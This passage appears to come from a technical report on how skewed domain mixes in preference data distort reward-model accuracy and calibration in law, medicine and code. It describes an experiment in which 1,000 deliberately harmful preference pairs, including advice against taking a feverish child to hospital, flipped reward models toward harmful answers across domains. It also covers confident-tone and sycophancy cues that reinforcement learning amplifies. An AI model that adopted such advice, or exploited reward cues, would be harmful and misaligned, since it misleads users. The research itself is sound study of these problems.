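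Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and found that difficulty checking answers also affects the feedback people write. They call this "verifiability" and list it as one of four barriers to good feedback. Participants used chatbots for writing, coding, image editing, research and search, so the interviews do not show how much worse the problem is for law or medicine.

The most direct test would have both lawyers or doctors and the people who asked the questions rate the same answers. Ferreira and colleagues ran a weaker version of this with their cooking and DIY assistant. They asked three annotators to rate 100 conversations from the user's point of view, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. With ratings reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time (kappa 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa 0.22).

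Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter standards among the annotators, whose ratings averaged 2.7 against the users' 3.4. But the 3.4 is the average over all rated conversations. In a sample with 20 conversations at each rating level, the users' average is 3.0. If the 2.7 covers that sample, the annotators were only slightly stricter, and most of the disagreement must have been about which conversations were good.

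Some of the disagreement between users and annotators probably comes from things a transcript does not show. Users who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. Recipes scored 4.01 and DIY jobs 3.72, which Ferreira and colleagues think may be because the recipes were better edited. Ratings also clustered at 1 and 5, so people with a middling experience were probably less likely to rate. The study shows that a user's rating is a poor guide to an outsider's. The annotators judged satisfaction and had no special knowledge of cooking or DIY, so we can't tell from their ratings whether experts would find errors that users missed.

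In law and medicine, the difference between users and experts could be larger, because the user often never learns whether the answer was right. A cook finds out within the hour whether the cake has risen, but the tenant may not find out about the repealed statute until the landlord's solicitor replies months later, if at all.

### What survives in implicit feedback

Implicit feedback still has a selection problem, even though users don't have to click anything to give it. They have to write another message, and that message has to reveal what they thought of the answer. The data behind the WildReward model show how much this requirement leaves out.

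Peng and colleagues started from WildChat's 4.8 million conversations and removed many with hand-written rules. They do not publish a topic breakdown of what they removed or kept, so the losses in the second column are inferred from the rules.

| What the rules remove | What probably goes with it |
|---|---|
| Languages other than English and Chinese | All feedback from speakers of other languages |
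| Queries that involve images | Visual design, photographs of a rash or a broken pipe |
| Queries that need tools such as web search or running code | Questions about current law, prices or news, and some data analysis |
| Trivial queries, such as questions about the model's identity | Greetings and small talk |
| Queries that rely on outside material, such as a document | Questions about a contract or a test result |
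| Histories of more than 20 turns, queries under five words, answers under ten words | Long role-play and quick look-ups |

Several of these rules probably filter out a larger share of law and health conversations than coding conversations. Answering a tenant's question may require a web search to check whether a statute is still in force, or a copy of the lease to interpret a clause. Programmers usually paste their code into the chat.

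Peng and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify the follow-up messages in a sample of 10,000 exchanges. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. So if someone gets a good explanation of notice periods and then asks for dinner recipes, the exchange adds nothing to the legal data.

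For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues had the same model sort follow-up messages into the five levels described earlier, then corrected the labels in two ways before discarding the neutral messages. First, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled one with positive feedback within two turns of it, an idea that had held for 90% of the 20 examples they tested. This relabelling added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. Second, they looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels.

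The final dataset has about 186,000 examples. The 29% increase implies that roughly 55,000 of them, or three in ten, are positive. In the first sample, only one in 18 of the messages with any feedback was positive. The relabelling accounts for some of this change. Peng and colleagues also added the second-highest level, positive engagement, to collect more positive examples, and their instructions to the labelling model may have raised the number further. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions let the model use its own assessment of the answer, marking a good answer as positive and a poor one as rejected. Some of the recorded "user feedback" may therefore be the opinion of the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b. This could help in law if the model detects that a statute has been repealed and the user does not, but it could also introduce the model's own errors.

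The 572 corrected refusals are only 0.3% of the data. Peng and colleagues trained their smaller reward model with and without the correction. The correction raised the share of test pairs in which the model preferred a proper refusal of a harmful request from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the model should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. A few hundred labels in one narrow area can thus greatly improve or worsen a reward model's preferences there.

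The same problem probably occurs outside safety. A tenant told that the landlord may lawfully keep the deposit may reply angrily, and a patient may object when a chatbot correctly advises against antibiotics. Peng and colleagues describe no correction for such cases. For one evaluation set, two of the researchers read the negative examples and removed those that reflected only personal taste, which left 948 examples. They did not check the positive examples in the same way, so a grateful reply to a wrong answer would have stayed in.

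Coding complaints are probably well represented in the feedback left after filtering. A user whose program crashes has a clear reason to write back, and often an error message to paste. Three of the four sample corrections in the labelling instructions concern code or a calculation. This is a guess about proportions, but anyone could test it on the data Peng and colleagues have released.

### How builders mix public preference sets

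Researchers without access to a company's ratings usually combine public datasets. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined ten of them to train the RLHFlow reward models, which others have since built on. The shares below are based on their counts, which total 848,965 preference pairs on 335,160 prompts.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share of pairs | Share of prompts | Who judged the answers |
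|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 40.1% | 19.0% | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract (reasoning) | 161,927 | 19.1% | 22.7% | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 13.6% | 34.3% | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.0% | 9.3% | People |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 5.9% | 3.0% | GPT-3.5 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.4% | 2.6% | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.2% | 2.1% | People |
| Capybara | 14,811 | 1.7% | 4.4% | GPT-4 |
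| OpenOrca | 6,926 | 0.8% | 2.0% | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Math | 2,418 | 0.3% | 0.7% | GPT-4 |

OpenAI models judged about 68% of the pairs. Crowdworkers made the human judgements in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data described earlier. Only SHP records choices that ordinary people made for their own reasons. It pairs replies to Reddit questions, where more users had preferred one reply than the other. The mixture contains no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a commercial chatbot, so the rating habits of ChatGPT or Copilot users can have had little influence on it. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from ShareGPT, but GPT-4 judged the answers.

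The task mix of this collection depends mainly on what its builders chose to include. The sets devoted to reasoning, code and maths make up 25% of the pairs, which is close to coding's share of Arena votes. Arena's share comes from visitors choosing to ask about code, whereas the 25% here comes from Dong and colleagues adding datasets that researchers had built for code and reasoning to an earlier mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and a summarisation set.

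Dong and colleagues also changed the proportions by how they formed pairs. When a prompt had several answers, they compared every answer with every other and dropped only the ties, so four answers can give up to six pairs. UltraFeedback averages 5.3 pairs per prompt, while HH-RLHF has one. HH-RLHF supplies a third of the prompts but only a seventh of the pairs, and UltraFeedback's share of the pairs is double its share of the prompts. If training gives every pair equal weight, an UltraFeedback prompt counts about five times as much as an HH-RLHF prompt on the same topic. Pairs per prompt are therefore another multiplier in the selection formula.

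Dong and colleagues also removed about 10% of the data, including pairs whose two scores were close. For SHP, they kept only pairs in which one reply had more than twice the score of the other, with at most five pairs per question to stop popular threads from dominating. But the score rule may also remove pairs on technical questions, because readers who cannot tell a right reply from a wrong one might vote for both about equally. Without counts by forum before and after filtering, this remains a conjecture.

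SHP covers 18 forums, and Dong and colleagues name four of them, on academia, baking, engineering and changing one's mind in a debate. None of the four concerns law or medicine, and the other 14 are unnamed, so we can't tell from their description how much legal or medical material SHP contains. A legal forum of average size would supply roughly 5,200 pairs, or 0.6% of the mixture. By comparison, Ma and colleagues found that legal, consumer, housing and immigration questions made up about 1.1% of Australian conversations in WildChat, which is probably an underestimate. The votes would also come from the forum's readers, so they would have the same weakness as the tenant's thumbs up.

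Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) still used this mixture to train their reward model in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, although they count eight datasets in it where Dong and colleagues list ten. They suggest that the training data of some competing reward models may skew towards maths or code, which could explain why those models do well in some domains and badly in others. But they do not measure the task mix of any of these datasets, including their own.

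## How a skewed task mix produces errors in a reward model

When the task mix is skewed, some domains supply few of the preference pairs in the training data. The reward model may still score answers in these domains accurately by applying what it learned from other domains. If it scores them poorly, the shortage of pairs is only one of four possible causes, and adding more pairs would not fix all of them.

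### Four causes of error in a thin domain

If a reward model scores the tenant's letter that cites the repealed statute above one that cites current law, it may have trained on too few legal pairs, learned from unreliable labels, or started from a language model that lacks the relevant legal knowledge. It may also have picked up a cue from other domains that misleads in law, such as favoring more detailed answers.

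Each cause predicts a different result when a developer adds data or switches to a larger model.

| Cause | More pairs from the thin domain | More pairs from other domains | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Accuracy rises, by less with each addition | Accuracy rises if the skill carries over | Probably helps, since a better model needs fewer examples |
| Misleading cue | Helps only if the model learns to treat the cue differently in this domain | Strengthens the cue | Uncertain |
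| Unreliable labels | Helps slowly if the errors are random, and does harm if voters share them | Little change | Little change |
| Missing knowledge | Little change | Little change | Accuracy rises |

Collecting more pairs can compensate for random label errors, but not for errors that most voters share. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the gap between how often the better and the worse answer wins shrinks to 40% of its true size. A developer then needs about six times as many pairs (1 / 0.4²) to detect the gap with the same certainty.

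*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies control tasks, a setting far from chatbots, where adding preference data appeared to make results worse when the labels were noisy. In situations like those in the training data, the reward model trained on faulty labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on correct labels, but it was further away in the situations that came up during reinforcement learning. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data could therefore miss the problem.

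*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) provides data for distinguishing a shortage of examples from a weak base model in code. The researchers tested dozens of existing reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They also trained their own models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on more than 350,000 code pairs about the same five qualities.

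For correctness, size mattered a great deal. Paul and colleagues' smallest model scored 77.0% and their largest 94.3% after the same training. For speed, relevant training examples mattered more than size. Their smallest model picked the faster program in 80.0% of pairs, while none of the existing models in the comparison scored above 67.1%, though several were more than a hundred times larger. The comparison favors Paul and colleagues' models because they drew their training and test pairs from similar kinds of sources. Even so, the small model's 13-point lead is hard to explain without the training data.

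For legal answers, judging whether a statute is in force may depend on knowledge, as judging correctness does. But a small model could probably learn from a modest number of preference pairs that a good demand letter sets a deadline.

### A cue that helps in code and misleads in medicine

A cue learned from a large domain can cause errors in a small one. Suppose that in every pair, one answer has a more confident tone than the other. Users prefer the confident answer in 70% of coding pairs and 40% of medical pairs. The reward model can use only this cue, so it adds a single weight, w, to the score of the confident answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that the confident answer wins is sigmoid(w).

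If the confident answer wins a share q of all the training pairs, the average loss is −q log sigmoid(w) − (1 − q) log(1 − sigmoid(w)). This is smallest when sigmoid(w) equals q, so training fits the overall share of wins. With 98 coding pairs for every 2 medical ones, that share is

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.694,

which gives w = 0.82. The model scores the confident answer higher in every pair. It is right on 70% of coding pairs and on 40% of medical pairs, so a coin toss would do better in medicine. Ten times as much data with the same mix would give the same result.

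A balanced mix does not fix this. At 50 to 50, the fitted share falls to 55% and w to 0.20. Because w is still positive, the model ranks every pair as before, only with less confidence. Once medical pairs exceed two-thirds of the data, the ranking flips and the model gets the coding judgements wrong.

| Training mix, coding to medical | Fitted chance that the confident answer wins | Accuracy on coding pairs | Accuracy on medical pairs |
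|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 2 | 69.4% | 70% | 40% |
| 50 to 50 | 55% | 70% | 40% |
| 20 to 80 | 46% | 30% | 60% |
| Any mix, with a separate weight for each domain | 70% in coding, 40% in medicine | 70% | 60% |

Only a weight that depends on the domain corrects the medical error without making the coding results worse. Developers can also count some pairs more heavily in training, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does to adapt Arena votes to expert and scientific prompts. In this example, counting each medical pair several times would only move the model to a lower row of the table.

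Real reward models take the prompt as input, so they can learn to score a confident tone differently in medicine. In principle, about 100 medical pairs would be enough to show, at two standard errors, that the confident answer wins less than half the time. A dataset of 100,000 pairs with a 98 to 2 mix has 2,000 medical pairs.

The task mix still affects how much the average loss falls when the model learns separate weights for the two domains. At 98 to 2, separate weights lower the loss from 0.616 to 0.612, or 0.6%. At 50 to 50, they lower it from 0.688 to 0.642, or 6.7%. A short training run may never achieve the smaller reduction. In this example, balancing the data helps only by increasing the loss reduction from treating the two domains differently.

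The same logic applies with many datasets and many cues. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the score from a model trained on several datasets as a weighted combination of their influences. Nobody chooses the weights explicitly. One part of the score is common to all the datasets, and the rest is a drift specific to each.

Ye and colleagues found that the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with answer length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). Their method penalises these correlations during training and brought them close to zero.

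They also compared it with RLHFlow's reward model, which uses a base model of the same size and apparently the same mixture of public preference datasets. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, their model's accuracy on reasoning questions was 93.1%, compared with 86.4% for RLHFlow's. On safety it was 91.1% compared with 87.8%, and on easy chat questions 98.7% compared with 99.4%. So how a model uses cues can change its accuracy by domain even if the task mix stays the same. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o supplied some of the cue scores, which added information that RLHFlow's model didn't have.

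Testing a reward model on held-out coding pairs would not reveal that it relies on a cue that fails in medicine. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore proposes testing such models both on held-out pairs from their training domain and on pairs from unseen domains.

### Whether competence carries over

A task mix skewed towards code may do little harm if learning to judge code also improves a reward model's judgement of other answers. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 52,574 pairs of programs written for the same problem, in which one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. They then gave a reward model extra training on these pairs and on mismatched pairs, in which the rejected program solved a different problem. On RM-Bench, a benchmark whose answer pairs differ in subtle ways, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.9% on code. It also rose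 from 80.6% to 83.0% on chat and from 75.0% to 79.9% on maths, but hardly changed on safety.

Zhu and colleagues describe their model as trained only on code, but this is true only of the extra training, which started from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong general reward model. The result therefore suggests that further training on code alone did not harm a model that already had broad training, and may have helped it. It does not show that training on code pairs from scratch could teach a model to judge chat. Zhu and colleagues also report a single figure per model without repeated training runs, so part of the gain could be chance.

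Paul and colleagues tested CodeScaler and its starting model on their own benchmark. They also tested the general reward model InternLM2 7B and a variant of it that, judging by its name, had extra training on 100,000 code examples.

| Quality of code | Skywork 8B | CodeScaler 8B | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 7B with extra code training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 87.3% | 87.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
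| Speed | 64.6% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 56.1% |
| Memory use | 71.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% | 59.2% |
| Readability | 75.1% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| Security | 75.0% | 73.3% | 63.6% | 60.5% |
| All pairs | 80.0% | 79.1% | 71.7% | 70.5% |

In both cases, extra training on code slightly raised accuracy on correctness and lowered the average. The standard error of each average is about 0.4 points, so CodeScaler's fall of 0.9 points could be due to chance. But the smaller CodeScaler models also scored below Skywork models of the same size (78.0% against 79.3%, and 73.8% against 75.6%).

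In Paul and colleagues' tests, CodeScaler was clearly better than Skywork at tasks close to CodeScaler's training data. It was better at finding fully correct solutions to programming contest problems. On pairs altered to fool a judge, it scored 72 to 75%, depending on the language, against 57 to 58% for Skywork.

It is odd that training on correct programs would help a model judge chat but not the readability of code. Perhaps RM-Bench and CodeScaler's training pairs both reward spotting small errors in otherwise good answers, and that skill carries over but taste in code style does not. A good first check on this conjecture would be to repeat Zhu and colleagues' training with several random seeds.

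Other specialised models give weaker support for transfer. AceCodeRM, a reward model for code, scored 66.7% on RM-Bench's chat questions in its 7-billion-parameter version and 73.7% in its 32-billion-parameter version, both well below Skywork's 80.6%. The two versions did better than guessing, but without scores for their base models, we can't tell how much of that came from training on code.

Paul and colleagues found that reward models made for maths were above average at judging code, but only on the correctness of algorithms. AceMath 72B, for example, scored 84.8% on correctness and 53% to 62% on the other four qualities.

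*OpenReward* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on only 27,000 examples about long, knowledge-heavy answers beat two rival reward models on benchmarks unlike its training data. This supports the idea that a modest amount of the right data can help a reward model do well on unfamiliar tasks, although the rivals differed in more than their data.

### How faults spread between domains

If skills carry over, mistakes may too. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this with two Skywork reward models already trained on 26 million curated pairs. One was built on Llama 3.1, and the other was the Qwen3 model that Zhu and colleagues started from.

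Puri and Prakash further trained each model on just 1,000 pairs, all from medicine or all from finance, in which the preferred answer contained plausible but harmful advice. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The preferred answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, while the rejected one says a doctor must see the child that day.

Puri and Prakash tried to rule out simpler explanations. Harmful and sound answers had similar length and similar amounts of hedging. Half of the harmful answers did something dangerous and the other half failed to do something necessary, so the model couldn't rely on a preference for action or caution. One language model wrote the training pairs and a different one wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight domains. As a control, they trained a version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were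 sound and the preferred one was more polite.

The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test domain | Before extra training | After politeness pairs | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
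| Careers | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Computer security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |

The harmful preference averaged 86.0% after extra training on medical pairs and 97.3% after extra training on financial ones, across the seven domains outside that training. The Qwen-based model reached 91.5% and 95.7% across all eight domains. The errors on legal pairs came entirely from extra training on other subjects, so a reward model can judge legal pairs badly for reasons unrelated to how many it has seen.

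A general benchmark would barely have revealed the fault. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after training on the financial pairs and to 78.5% after training on the medical ones, but both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model.

Puri and Prakash found that, before the extra training, the Llama-based model scored sound answers about 37 points higher than harmful ones on average. Training on the politeness pairs alone reduced this gap to 3 points, which would also change the model's stated confidence, but left the order of most pairs intact. Training on the harmful pairs reversed the gap, so that harmful answers scored about 3 points higher. After the first 10 of 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the gap had shrunk to 8 or 9 points, but the model still preferred the sound answer in more than 90% of pairs. Narrow extra training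 of any kind seems to bring the scores closer together, after which a small shift in one direction is enough to reverse their order.

The effect spread to other kinds of questions but did not become a general preference for harm. On open-ended questions, such as what the chatbot would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after training on medical pairs and 37% after training on financial ones. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell by 11.0 and 6.6 points, respectively, but it did not start to prefer unsafe answers on them.

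The size of the effect is uncertain. Puri and Prakash ran most configurations once and at one dose, and both reward models came from the same lab. The training and test pairs shared a method for writing prompts. The politeness control also raised the harmful preference to 9.5%, possibly because the politer answers tended to be less specific and the harmful answers in the main experiment were the more reassuring ones.

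The set-up is also much harsher than an ordinary skew. Every label was wrong in the same way, and the model was trained on the bad pairs last, with no other data mixed in. In a dataset the size of RLHFlow's, 1,000 such pairs would make up about 0.1% of the data and would probably have far less effect. Adjusting a general reward model on a small batch of user ratings from one product would be closer to these conditions, especially if those users tended to miss the same errors.

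Before the extra training, the Llama-based model preferred the sound answer in all 799 pairs, including the legal and medical ones, which is encouraging for domains with little feedback. But a language model wrote these pairs to contrast sound and harmful advice, and real answers probably differ less clearly.

### Experiments that vary the mix

Few researchers have varied the mix of preference data and measured accuracy in each domain, and their results disagree.

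*DMoERM* (2024) trained reward models on every combination of three kinds of data (role-play, chitchat and text creation) and tested each model on all three. A model trained only on role-play pairs had 56.7% accuracy on role-play. Adding chitchat pairs lowered this to 54.2%, adding text creation pairs instead lowered it to 53.3%, and adding both lowered it to 52.0%, even though the role-play pairs were still in the training set. Accuracy also fell in the other two categories when the model trained on all three kinds of data instead of one, from 54.3% to 51.5% for chitchat and from 58.1% to 54.8% for text creation.

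All these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the table has no error margins, so any single difference could be chance. But each of the nine additions lowered accuracy in the category concerned. Models trained on one category scored only 50 to 52% on the other two, so training on one barely helped on the others.

Paul and colleagues found the opposite within code. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model several times, each time on 50,000 pairs, and varied only which programming languages the pairs came from, so this is close to the cleanest test.

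When trained only on Python pairs, the model scored 86.0% on Python but only 70 to 74% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java. When trained on pairs from all eight languages, it scored 85.2% on Python and 83 to 88% on those five. Replacing much of the Python data lowered the Python score by less than one point and raised each of the other five by 12 to 15 points. The JavaScript score barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.6%, perhaps because JavaScript has more in common with Python than those five languages do.

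They ran a similar comparison across the five qualities of code. A model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, while a model trained on all five kinds scored 86.1%. The combined model also beat the single-quality models on the other four qualities, although its training set was larger. Most training examples included an instruction naming the quality or qualities to judge, which let the model weigh cues differently for each. The instructions explain only a small part of the gain, since removing them lowered the average from 89.8% to 87.9%.

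The two-domain example suggests why the studies disagree. Pairs from another domain help when the same cues mark good answers in both domains, and hurt when a cue that marks a good answer in one marks a bad answer in the other. Working programs in Go and Java are good for much the same reasons, but a quality that improves a role-play reply may be a fault in an essay.

*RM-OPD* (2026) also found some interference in reward models that write out their assessments. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of specialist domains lowered accuracy on chat from 59.4% to 58.1%, while training separate specialists first and then using them to teach a single model raised it to 61.0%. These differences on chat are small, but teaching from specialists beat mixed training by 5.3 points on creative writing and 6.8 points on professional content.

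None of these experiments varied the share of legal or medical pairs, and none raised a domain's share in small steps. The language experiments compared having no data from a domain with having a substantial amount, but real training data usually contain at least a few legal and medical pairs. Going from no pairs to a few hundred may matter much more than going from a 1% share to 5%.

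## Reward model calibration by domain, and what follows in training

A skewed task mix can distort a reward model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If the model gave a legal answer only a 55% chance of being the better of two, and that figure were reliable, a developer could ask a lawyer or give the score less weight. But most published calibration figures pool all domains, which can hide poor calibration in any one of them.

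### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. For a preference pair, the confidence is the probability that the model gives to the answer it scores higher, so it is at least 50%. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, follow the common practice of sorting predictions into ten bins of equal width. The formula is

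ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, N is the total number of pairs, acc(b) is the share of the bin's pairs on which the model chose the better answer, and conf(b) is its average confidence on them.

In the earlier example with 98 coding pairs for every 2 medical ones, the reward model could use only one cue, a confident tone. It gave the confident answer in each pair a 69.4% chance of winning, so all the pairs fall into one calibration bin.

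| Test pairs | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 69.4% | 69.4% | 0 points |
| Coding only | 69.4% | 70% | 0.6 points |
| Medical only | 69.4% | 40% | 29.4 points |

The pooled error is zero because the coding and medical errors have opposite signs and cancel. The medical error is 49 times as large as the coding error, but there are 49 times as many coding pairs. If every ECE is computed with the same bins, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the domains' ECEs weighted by their size, and it can be far lower. Even that average is only 1.2 points here, so the developer has to look at the medical figure separately.

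*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that ECE falls to zero for any model that always states its average accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It also doesn't reveal the problem when the domains are pooled. The model above scores 0.212, and a model with a separate weight for each domain scores 0.211. On the medical pairs alone, they score 0.326 and 0.240, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.250.

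ECE tends to be too high on a small domain slice because the formula adds up the absolute values of chance errors in the bins. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 pairs, spread evenly over the five bins above 50%, would have an ECE of about 7 points. With 1,600 pairs, it would be about 2 points. An ECE of 7 points on 100 legal pairs is no evidence of poor calibration, but 29 points on 100 medical pairs would be.

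### Published measurements

Bai and colleagues set aside 35% of their data, instead of the usual 5%, to get enough test pairs for the calibration result described earlier. The test pairs had the same task mix as the training data, so we cannot infer from the result how the model would do on subjects that crowdworkers seldom raised.

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries, after translating the source texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German.

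| Translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

LeVine and colleagues tested a change of language here and left changes of subject to future work. In a second experiment, they inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the answers. With slight garbling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became over-confident. With heavier garbling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. If a change of subject has the same effect, the riskiest domains would be those that look familiar. For example, a legal letter reads much like the business letters a reward model has trained on.

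The model was also insensitive to prompts. Its accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected when the prompts consisted of random words. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt cannot learn to treat a confident tone differently in medicine than in other domains. But the model in this test was small by current standards, and judging a summary may depend less on the prompt than judging an answer to a question does.

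In 2026, Peng and colleagues reported an expected calibration error of 2.76% for WildReward, a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages, and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model, on the Normal part of the RM-Bench benchmark. About half the pairs had a score difference above 0.2, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%. The larger WildReward model scores 78.4% across all pairs, so if the 87% refers to that model, its accuracy on the other half was about 70%.

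The 2.76% figure pools all of RM-Bench's domains. The smaller WildReward model had 65.8% accuracy on code and 79.3% on chat. To be calibrated in both, it would have to be about 13.5 points less confident on code than on chat, on average, and we can't tell from the pooled figure whether it is.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.18% on RewardBench, also without a split by domain. Its reward model estimates the probability of each grade from 1 to 9 for a single answer. The researchers grouped the grades into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The 5.18% is not comparable with the 2.76% for WildReward, because it measures calibration on how good one answer is, while the WildReward figure measures calibration on which of two answers is better. The 5.18% is also for a version with extra training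 on quality labels, without which the ECE was 10.62%.

Thies and colleagues compared reward models' overall ECE with their accuracy in each category of RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the best of four answers. A low ECE went with high accuracy most closely in safety and in Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers. The link was weakest in maths and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small error can ruin an answer in these categories, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. A low overall ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate in maths.

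*RoboJev* (2026) measures calibration separately by domain for a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The model's ECE was 3.2% on one type of robot arm and 14.8% on 459 attempts from unseen domains. In the unseen domains it was often under-confident, the opposite of the medical example, so a developer can't assume that unfamiliar subjects always produce over-confidence. *RoboJev* recommends checking labelled examples from a new domain before choosing a threshold.

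### Platt scaling

Peng and colleagues obtained their 2.76% after Platt scaling, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Take pairs whose better answer is known, and calculate the score difference d between the answer the model prefers and the other one.
2. Find the two numbers a and b for which sigmoid(a × d + b) best predicts whether the model chose correctly. The usual criterion is the average of −log of the probability given to what actually happened.
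3. Keep a and b fixed, and use the same formula to calculate the confidence for new pairs.

This can repair the error in the earlier example, where all the scores of a well-calibrated model were tripled. Fitting gives a = 1/3 and b = 0, which brings the model's confidence on the tenant's pair back from 97% to the correct 77%.

Platt scaling can't correct the medical error if the developer fits it on pooled data. The score difference in that example is 0.82 for every pair, and sigmoid(0.82) is 69.4%, the pooled accuracy, so the best fit is a = 1 and b = 0, which changes nothing. If the developer fits the medical pairs alone and keeps b at zero, sigmoid(0.82 × a) must equal the medical accuracy of 40%, which gives a = −0.49. The negative sign means that the developer should reverse the model's choice in medicine.

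Platt scaling gives every pair with the same score difference the same confidence. If a model is right on 85% of coding pairs and 60% of legal pairs at that difference, a single confidence can't be correct for both. If the scaling were fitted on a sample with nine coding pairs for every legal one, it would assign a confidence of 82.5%. In a product for tenants with nine legal questions for every coding one, the model would be right only 62.5% of the time, so the confidence would be 20 points too high even when averaged across both domains.

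Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the RM-Bench pairs and calculated the ECE on the other half, so their result shows how well the method works when the task mix stays about the same.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so tripling the scores in one domain doesn't change which answer is returned. Errors that change the order do matter, and the more answers the chatbot writes, the more likely it is to return one that the reward model overrates.

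Suppose that the true quality of a chatbot's answers has a standard deviation of 1 in both code and law. The reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in code and 2 in law. If all the quantities follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers has these average gains over a single answer:

| Domain | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
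| Code | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Law | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The predicted gain is twice as large in law as in code, but the real gain in law is half that in code. Multiplying the legal scores by 0.2 would calibrate them and lower the predicted gain in law to its true value of 0.79. The same answers would still score highest, so recalibration would correct the developer's expectations without improving the legal answers. Improving those answers requires a reward model that judges law better.

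Random errors in a reward model only reduce the gain from using it to choose answers, while a misleading cue can make the gain negative. If half of the chatbot's medical answers sound confident, the reward model from the earlier example will pick a confident-sounding one from four answers 94% of the time. Patients in that example prefer answers that don't sound confident, so they would be better off with one picked at random.

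### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal result, which *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses as a starting point, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. A score difference of d between two answers therefore multiplies their odds by e^(d/β).

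With β = 0.25, the 0.82 difference in score for a confident tone multiplies the odds of using that tone by about 26, so a chatbot that used it in half of its medical answers would end up using it in 96% of them. A reward model calibrated on medical pairs would score the confident answer 0.41 lower than the other, and the share would fall to 17%. The pooled ECE was zero, but the chatbot answers each medical question separately, so the coding answers don't cancel the error.

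*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for coding agents, derives a general version of this. If the reward is a calibrated estimate of the probability that the agent's attempt is good, it does not bias the updates on average. If the estimate is miscalibrated, it biases the update in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the true success rate, so the bias is largest where that gap is largest, regardless of the average gap over all tasks.

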